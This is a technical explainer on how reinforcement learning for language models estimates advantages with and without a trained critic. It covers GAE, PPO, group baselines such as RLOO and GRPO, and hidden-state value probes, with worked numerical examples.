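# Implicit critics in reinforcement learning for language models: estimating advantages without a value network

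## What a critic does in reinforcement learning for language models

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output receives a score, and an optimizer adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, usually to make their answers more helpful or more often correct. For years the standard method trained both the language model and a critic, a second network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Many newer methods train no critic and instead get similar information from the scores of several sampled answers, the model that does the scoring, the language model's token probabilities, or measures of the language model's uncertainty. An implicit critic is any quantity that does one of the critic's jobs but is not the output of a trained value network. A trained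 critic does three jobs, and how well an implicit critic can replace it depends on the job.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software samples one, attaches it to the text, and repeats until an end marker comes up. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of its token probabilities:

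$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and a rollout is one complete sampled answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) points out that in text, unlike in robotics and most games, the next state is simply the current state with one token appended. The environment is therefore deterministic, and anyone can return to an intermediate state by feeding the partial answer back into the model.

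The score normally comes only at the end of the answer, as an outcome reward. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give 1 or 0. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers train a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations and trained the reward model to give the chosen one the highest score. Later work mostly uses pairs of answers and the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. If one answer scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

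### The KL penalty to a reference policy

A reward model is trustworthy only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy under optimization pressure soon produces text that does not. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for drifting away from a reference policy, a frozen copy of an earlier model:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

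The average of the log-ratio over rollouts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using it. It acts like a bonus for variety, and it keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, where raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

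The coefficient $\beta$ needs tuning. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty splits into one term per token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which every token is penalized by $\beta$ times its own log-ratio and the last token also receives the whole score from the reward model. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is 0.18, and at $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.009. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows a real summary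 scored this way, with 4.50 on the final token and only KL penalties on the rest. Although every token has a penalty, only the final token's reward includes information about quality.

### Value, advantage and a two-token example

The value $V(s)$ of a partial answer is the reward to expect if the policy finishes it. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing that token, minus the value of the state before it. It measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Since attaching a token leads to exactly one next state, the advantage takes a simple form:

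$$A(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with token $t$, and the value after the last token is zero.

In a toy example, the policy writes two tokens, and there is no KL penalty. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second is C, which gives a reward of 1, or D, which gives 0. The policy picks C with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The value is therefore 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after A, and 0.2 after B.

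| Rollout | Probability | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.4 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A, D | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B, C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| B, D | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

In each row the advantages add up to the reward minus 0.5, because the value after the first token is added once and subtracted once. Intermediate values cancel in the same way for an answer of any length. In the row B, C, the rollout succeeded because C made up for B, which was a bad start. The token advantages show this, but a method that uses only the rollout's reward treats both tokens as equally good.

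### The policy gradient and what one may subtract from the reward

Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the derivative of that sum into an average over sampled rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

In the policy gradient, each sampled token contributes the direction of parameter change that makes it more likely, scaled by a weight, here the reward $R$.

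In the toy example, suppose the only trainable quantity is the model's raw score (its logit) for A as the first token, with B's logit fixed. When A has probability 0.5, $\nabla\log\pi$ is +0.5 if the policy samples A and −0.5 if it samples B. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15. The estimate from a single rollout is +0.5 for A then C, −0.5 for B then C, and zero whenever D comes second. This estimate has the correct mean, but its variance is 0.1025, so its standard deviation is about twice the true gradient.

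The usual remedy is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward. Any number $b(s)$ will do as long as it depends only on the state and not on the token about to come:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$
$$=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

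The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing every token up by the same amount leaves them unchanged. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a slightly more general version in which $b$ may depend on everything that came before the token. By the same argument, an implementation can omit KL penalties on earlier tokens from a later token's weight.

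Subtracting 0.5 in the toy example makes every estimate either +0.25 or −0.25. The mean is still 0.15, and the variance drops to 0.04. Subtracting the value *after* the first token, 0.8 following A and 0.2 following B, would break the rule because that value depends on which token was sampled. It predicts the reward better than 0.5 does, but the remaining reward then averages zero after either token, and so does the gradient for the first choice. The policy would never learn to prefer A. This mistake is easy to make with implicit critics, which are often computed from the sampled token itself.

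The best practical weight is the advantage. Schulman and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that it gives almost the lowest variance possible. For the first token in the toy example, the variance is zero, because A has weight +0.3, B has weight −0.3, and every rollout yields a gradient estimate of exactly 0.15. But nobody knows the true advantages of a real model's tokens.

### The critic and its value head

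A critic estimates advantages by predicting values. It is typically another copy of a language model in which a value head, which outputs a single number, replaces the layer that assigns probabilities to the vocabulary. Developers often initialize it from the reward model, which has the same architecture. The reward model's score is used only at the end of an answer, whereas the value head makes a prediction at every token. Some implementations put the value head on the policy network, as in the pseudocode for *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). That saves a network, but the shared weights are then trained on both the policy loss and the value loss.

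The critic learns by regression. For each state in a rollout, the optimizer reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the reward that followed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with a KL penalty, the target is the score minus the penalties still to come. In the toy example, the target after A is 1 in four rollouts out of five and 0 in the fifth, and the constant that minimizes the squared error is their average, 0.8. Given enough noisy outcomes, the critic thus learns correct values. This is harder for long answers, because nearly every state along the way is new and has only one outcome.

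### Generalized advantage estimation

Given a critic $V_\phi$, there are two obvious ways to estimate an advantage. One can wait for the actual reward and subtract the prediction at the current state. Or one can take a single step and compare the two predictions on either side of the token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper, blends them. It starts from the one-step error

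$$\delta_t=\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)+r_t$$

and adds up the errors from token $t$ to the end with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

In code, this takes one pass from the end of the answer to the start, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Language-model work usually sets it to 1, since a correct answer shouldn't be worth less for being longer.

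The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is the one-step error. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the actual reward minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. For the rollout B, C with a perfect critic, the first token's estimate is −0.3 + 0.8$\lambda$, which is −0.3 at $\lambda=0$, +0.46 at $\lambda=0.95$ and +0.5 at $\lambda=1$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the first token's estimate depend more on the random choice of the second token. This effect averages out across many rollouts, but it raises the variance of the first-token gradient from zero at $\lambda=0$ to 0.04 at $\lambda=1$.

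With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ would therefore always be the best choice. Because real critics are imperfect, the next table gives the expected gradient for the first token under three critics.

| Critic's predictions after A and after B | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no distinction) | 0 | 0.1425 | 0.15 |
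| 0.4 and 0.6 (wrong order) | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The critic's errors do not change the average policy gradient at $\lambda=1$, because its prediction serves only as a baseline that depends on the state. At $\lambda=0$, a critic that wrongly ranks A below B trains the policy in the wrong direction, and more rollouts will not correct this.

The middle column looks harmless only because the toy example is two tokens long. In an answer of a thousand tokens, $\lambda=0.95$ gives the final reward a weight of $0.95^{999}$ at the first token, which is less than $10^{-22}$, so the early tokens learn only from the critic's predictions. One fix is to make $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $H$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$. With $\alpha=1.5$, the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token, even in a long answer.

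This may be why advice on $\lambda$ from robotics transfers poorly to language models. In their simulated walking and balancing tasks, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and found the bias at $\lambda=0$ excessive. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project got notably stable training with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, training at $\lambda=1$ was unstable and took many more steps to shorten answers than training at lower values. Those runs used four training problems each, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training sets.

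### Proximal policy optimization

The algorithm that usually surrounds this estimate is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its purpose is to get several updates out of each batch of rollouts, which are expensive to generate, without letting the policy run away from the data. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the rollout took place, and maximizes

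$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\hat A_t\,\rho_t,\ \hat A_t\,\bar\rho_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. For example, if token A has advantage +0.3 and $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective grows as A becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the probability 0.6. Past that point, this sample contributes no gradient. If other updates lower A's probability instead, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still raises it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the 2017 experiments averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on policy updates. Clipping and the KL penalty do not replace each other, because clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while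 the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole run.

In each PPO cycle on a language model, the policy generates a batch of rollouts, the reward model or automatic check scores them, and the reference policy is used to compute the KL penalties. The critic predicts a value at every token, and GAE turns the rewards and predictions into advantages. These stay fixed while several passes over the batch update the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with its squared error. The advantages must be computed with the critic from before its update. In the extreme case described in the 2015 paper, a critic that first fits the new batch perfectly makes every one-step error zero, so the policy gets no gradient.

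### Three jobs in one network

The critic's simplest function is to supply a baseline. In the toy example, using a single number for the prompt, 0.5, removes more than half of the variance. An inaccurate baseline adds some noise, but it cannot bias the gradient as long as it does not depend on the sampled token.

Credit assignment means deciding how much each token contributed to the final reward, and it requires a more accurate critic. It depends on the differences between neighbouring predictions (+0.3 for A and −0.3 for B), and a critic can be roughly right everywhere and still get small differences wrong. These differences are usually small. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how the chance of success changed from step to step in solutions to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. Their method, VinePPO, estimates such differences without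 a learned value network by restarting the policy from points inside the answer and averaging the rewards of the continuations.

Bootstrapping means using a predicted value in place of the reward that later tokens would bring. It removes the randomness of the second token from the first token's score, but it also causes all the bias in the table above. It can also be useful for purposes other than credit assignment, such as when a length limit cuts off a rollout and the critic's prediction can replace the missing outcome.

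Setting $\lambda=1$ removes bootstrapping but keeps the baseline, which is recomputed at every token. The tokens in the rollout B, C then get advantages of +0.5 and +0.8, so B still gets credit it did not earn, and only averaging over many rollouts corrects this. In the simulated control tasks of Wei and colleagues, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of a lightly bootstrapped version, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size, so light bootstrapping added almost nothing beyond the baseline, at least in those tasks.

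### Why many groups stopped training critics

The first objection to the critic was the memory and computation it requires. PPO with a reward model uses four models (policy, critic, reward model and reference policy) and trains two of them. For a policy of 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated that the critic and its optimizer take 112 GB of GPU memory, about as much as the policy needs, and running and training the critic adds computation to every batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raised the same objection and added that scoring only the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at each token. It introduced GRPO, which uses the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt as its baseline. The *DeepSeek-R1* report, on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, acknowledged that well-tuned PPO could perform comparably but considered the tuning it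 required a disadvantage. After R1's success, most open-source projects dropped the critic.

A critic's value predictions can be inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model after an extensive search for good PPO settings. They closely approximated the true value of each intermediate step by averaging the rewards from 256 continuations. Even late in training, only 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of those values, and the errors grew toward the end of the answer. For most of training, the critic was about as accurate as random guessing at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point.

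Yet these critics did well on the usual measure, with predictions that accounted for 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards. Most of that variance plausibly lies between easy and hard problems, or between answers already on track and answers already bound to fail. A critic that captures those differences makes a good baseline, but it can still be nearly useless for comparing possible next steps, which credit assignment requires. The test covers one family of tasks and one type of critic, so it does not show that a value network must fail at this.

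By 2026 some groups had returned to trained critics, as in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026).

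## Setting the baseline without a value network

Supplying a baseline is the easiest of the critic's three jobs to do without a network, because it takes only one number per prompt that does not depend on the sampled answer. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the whole answer, rather than each token, as one action and the prompt as the only state, because the reward arrives only at the end. Every token in a rollout then gets the same weight, the reward minus the baseline. The model can still learn which tokens to choose, because helpful tokens appear more often in rollouts with positive weights.

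Part of their evidence came from using PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. At $\lambda=1$ the critic only supplies a baseline, so a baseline that takes less compute might work as well.

### The reward of a greedy answer

The simplest form of REINFORCE weights each sampled answer by its full reward, without subtracting a baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ReMax* on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the reward failed to improve, which they attributed to the high variance of the gradients. Ahmadian and colleagues considered variance a minor problem for language models, because a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests,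 since Ahmadian and colleagues also recommended subtracting at least the running average of all past rewards. If a reward model scores most answers near 4, training without a baseline raises the probability of good and bad sampled answers alike, with weights near 4. Subtracting a running average removes that shared part with almost no extra computation.

ReMax computes a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy samples one answer and then generates another greedily, taking the most probable token at every position. The weight is the reward of the sampled answer minus the reward of the greedy one. Because the greedy answer does not depend on the sampled tokens, the gradient stays unbiased. The method requires an extra generation per prompt, but the optimizer never trains on the greedy answer, and there is no critic to store. Li and colleagues estimated that this halves the GPU memory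 that PPO needs. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ReMax trained about twice as fast as PPO, and its answers had a win rate of 63.6% over PPO's, as judged by GPT-4.

Those experiments used reward-model scores. With pass/fail rewards, a greedy baseline is cruder because it can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$. The mean squared weight, a rough gauge of gradient noise, is $p(1-p)$ if the baseline equals $p$. It is $p$ if the baseline is 0, and $1-p$ if the baseline is 1. If $p=0.8$ and the greedy answer is right, the mean squared weight is 0.2, compared with 0.16 for an exact baseline and 0.8 for no baseline. But if $p=0.3$ and the greedy answer is right, it is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for no baseline, so subtracting the greedy baseline makes the gradient noisier.

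### Averaging over a group

The mean reward of several rollouts for a prompt is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, which a critic would predict before the first token. Training without a critic still uses a value estimate, but calculates it from sampled rewards instead of predicting it with a network, so Ahmadian and colleagues compare the group baseline to a "parameter-free value-function".

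Their method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples $G$ rollouts and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

RLOO leaves each rollout's own reward out of its baseline, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer being scored. Every rollout trains the policy and contributes to the other rollouts' baselines, whereas ReMax uses its greedy answer only as a baseline. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues on summaries and dialogue, RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. It also beat direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without sampling, and RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several samples.

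GRPO subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the mean but does not divide by $\sigma$. For four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$.

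| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |

Code may give different numbers because some libraries, by default, divide the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Here that gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and GRPO advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

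The group mean contains the rollout's own reward, so it seems to break the rule about baselines. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show in two lines why this is harmless:

$$\mu=\frac{R_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

RLOO's advantage is therefore Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. In the example, this factor is 4/3, which turns +0.75 into +1 and −0.25 into −0.33. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) likewise shows that, without the division, the mean gradient is $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the success probability. A higher learning rate compensates for this shrinkage if all groups are the same size. But if a pipeline drops rollouts that time out, and some groups shrink from eight rollouts to two, Dr. GRPO scales the gradient for those prompts by 1/2 instead of 7/8, an unevenness that RLOO avoids.

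A small group also makes the baseline noisy. With an exact baseline, the mean squared advantage would be $p(1-p)$. RLOO multiplies this by $G/(G-1)$, which doubles it with two rollouts and raises it by 14% with eight.

Even an exact mean is not always the best baseline. When PPO-style training reuses a batch for several updates, a probability ratio $w$ multiplies each rollout's term. In *When Right Meets Wrong*, Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive the variance-minimizing baseline as $\mathbb{E}[Rw^2]/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. If half the rollouts succeed, and $w$ is 1.2 for successes and 0.8 for failures, this baseline is 0.69, while the mean is 0.5. Their method approximates it as the group mean plus twice the covariance between reward and log-ratio, and they report that this reduces gradient variance by 25 to 35%.

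### What dividing by the standard deviation does

In a group of eight with seven correct answers, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65. In an evenly split group, every advantage is +1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the odd answer out, but not of the group as a whole. For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for one prompt, before clipping and any KL penalty, has a simple form. The update averages, over the group, each answer's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, and this average equals

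$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect answers. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Factor in GRPO ($\sigma$) | Factor in Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group has the largest factor under both methods. Dividing by $\sigma$ reduces the ratio of its factor to that of a lopsided group from 2.3 to 1.5.

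Over many groups, this changes what training maximizes. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success probability $p$, while GRPO with very large groups maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The slope is 2 at $p=0.5$ and 4.6 at both $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$, so a small gain in $p$ counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The effect is weaker with groups of ordinary size. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight rollouts, a prompt at $p=0.05$ gets only 54% of its large-group gradient, because so many of its groups contain no success, while a prompt at $p=0.5$ gets 93%. This reduces the hard prompt's relative weight from 2.3 to about 1.3.

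Liu and colleagues call this reweighting a difficulty bias and consider it a defect. Using a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that division raises the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented only by an adjustable success probability, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Whether to divide therefore depends partly on the goal. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy has no reason to do it, but the extra weight on hard problems may be useful when the training set contains many of them. Division gives just as much extra weight to nearly solved prompts, though, and these have little room to improve.

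GRPO also divides by the length of each answer. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each of its tokens gets −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 when it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers, and that it may explain some of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes this division too, and in their experiments wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer while accuracy held up. Every open-source PPO implementation they examined also divided by answer length, so the problem does not come from the group baseline.

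*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists the KL penalty as a third component that Dr. GRPO drops. Liu and colleagues considered the penalty unnecessary because an automatic check, unlike a reward model, does not become unreliable as the policy changes. GRPO and Dr. GRPO may therefore differ in three ways in an experiment that compares them, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation unless the other two differences are removed.

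### Groups in which all rewards are equal

If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO's formula becomes 0/0 in this case, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator. For $G$ rollouts with success probability $p$, the probability of such a group is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but 66% at $p=0.05$. Bay and Yearick put the average across the 215,608 problems at 44%.

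A critic that predicted 0.05 for the hard prompt would give each failure a weight of −0.05 and each success a weight of +0.95. RLOO gives every response in a group of eight failures a weight of zero, and gives a lone success +1. Because RLOO is unbiased, the mixed groups compensate on average for the groups with zero weights. Groups with equal rewards therefore waste computation but do not bias the average gradient.

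DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) addresses the waste by oversampling prompts and discarding the groups with $\sigma=0$. If 44% of groups have $\sigma=0$, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts as it keeps. DAPO still divides by the standard deviation. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) describes three more changes that DAPO makes to GRPO. First, it raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase further. With a limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2, for example, a token at probability 0.1 can rise to 0.128 rather than 0.12 before clipping stops the gradient. Second, it averages the loss over all tokens in the group instead of answer by answer, so tokens in long answers count as much as tokens in short ones. Third, it penalizes answers that run into the length limit.

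### Batch-wide statistics and records of past success

REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it can work with a single rollout per prompt. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), it also applies the KL penalty to each token and uses PPO's probability ratio. Because all prompts share one divisor, this normalization does not create GRPO's difficulty bias.

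The drawback of normalizing over the whole batch is that the baseline is less specific to each prompt. Suppose that a batch holds one hard prompt with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and one easy prompt with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0. The batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success gets +1 and every failure gets −1. An expected failure on the hard prompt therefore counts as much as a surprising one on the easy prompt. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the mean squared weight is 0.25 for every prompt, whereas an exact baseline would give 0.0475 for a prompt with $p=0.05$, about a fifth as much. Batch-wide normalization also lets every prompt contribute to the gradient, but for a prompt that the policy never solves, the update only pushes down whatever answers the policy happened to sample.

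An advantage estimate can combine group and batch statistics. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation gives a prompt-specific baseline without the difficulty bias. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) instead uses a weighted average of the prompt's mean and the batch's mean as the baseline. This helps most when groups are small and their means are unreliable.

The baseline can also come from past training steps. If the policy solved a problem in two of its last eight attempts, 0.25 is a reasonable baseline for the next attempt, and no group is needed. Xu and Ding's *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps such a running estimate for each prompt. An implementation has to read the estimate before updating it with the new reward, or the baseline will depend on the answer it is used to evaluate. An outdated estimate adds noise to the gradient when the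 policy has improved since the last visit, but it does not introduce bias. The larger problem, as Choi and colleagues point out, is that a prompt the policy has not yet tried has no history to estimate from. Xu and Ding's method therefore initializes each estimate with a substantial number of rollouts generated before training. Without them, the estimates become useful only after several passes over the data, and in a very large training set the policy may see most prompts just once.

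### Scores from a reward model

Most of the numbers so far are for pass/fail rewards. Reward-model scores are continuous, so exact ties are rare and almost every group produces a gradient. But dividing by the standard deviation becomes riskier, because it can give a near-tie as much weight as a clear preference. Suppose four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. Their standard deviation is 0.007, and GRPO gives the best and worst answers advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 give the same advantages. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the best answer to the worst 50.5% of the time in the first group and 98% in the second. RLOO and Dr. GRPO preserve this difference because they don't divide by the standard deviation.

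The division can also be useful with a reward model, because its scores may vary more on some prompts than on others. If they range over ten points on one kind of prompt and over one point on another, the first kind will dominate an update that only subtracts the mean.

The level of the scores is also arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data determine a unique reward function only after someone fixes the reward of one reference answer. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to every score for that prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Subtracting the group mean or the greedy answer's score cancels this offset exactly. Subtracting a batch mean does not, so answers to a prompt with a high offset get positive weights whatever their quality. This is a good reason to prefer a prompt-specific baseline when using a reward model.

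The placement of the KL penalty also matters. Ahmadian and colleagues include it in the reward before RLOO computes its averages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. If the penalty is part of the reward, rewards differ slightly even when every answer in a pass/fail group fails. GRPO's division would scale up these small differences into full-sized advantages that reflect only closeness to the reference policy.

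### Reading the value from the policy's hidden states

A larger group gives a better baseline, but it leaves room for fewer prompts in the batch. Choi and colleagues express this cost in a formula. A batch holds $B$ rollouts, $m$ for each of $B/m$ prompts, and each prompt has a fixed baseline. The covariance of the batch gradient is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

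Here $\Sigma_w$ measures how much the gradient varies between rollouts for the same prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ measures how much the average gradient varies from prompt to prompt. Averaging $m$ rollouts reduces only the variation within a prompt, so each prompt contributes $\Sigma_w/m+\Sigma_b$. Averaging over $B/m$ prompts multiplies this by $m/B$, which gives the formula.

With a fixed baseline, one rollout per prompt is always best. But a leave-one-out mean improves as $m$ grows. If rewards and gradients are only weakly related within a prompt, the noise in this mean multiplies $\Sigma_w$ by roughly $m/(m-1)$. The next table shows the resulting variance, in units of $1/B$, for an invented case with $\Sigma_w = 10$ and $\Sigma_b = 1$.

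| Rollouts per prompt | Exact baseline | Leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | not possible |
| 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 14 | 17.3 |
| 8 | 18 | 19.4 |
| 16 | 26 | 26.7 |

RLOO does best here with about four rollouts. An exact baseline that needed only two would cut the variance by almost another third.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, using success rates measured beforehand as fixed baselines. They compared 64 prompts with one rollout each against 8 prompts with eight rollouts each, and estimated the variance from Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square. The variance was higher with eight rollouts per prompt at all 20 training steps. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when all were mathematics problems, as expected if mixing domains increases $\Sigma_b$.

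Their method, POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), aims to get a good baseline from two rollouts. It uses hidden states, the vectors a language model computes at each token to make its prediction. A linear regression probe predicts the prompt's value from two averages of middle-layer hidden states, one over the last few tokens of the prompt and the other over the last few tokens of the reasoning. The probe also uses the mean token entropy of the whole output, of the reasoning and of the final answer. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these inputs total 5,123 numbers. Training already computes the hidden states when it evaluates a rollout's log-probabilities, so the probe needs no extra pass through the model.

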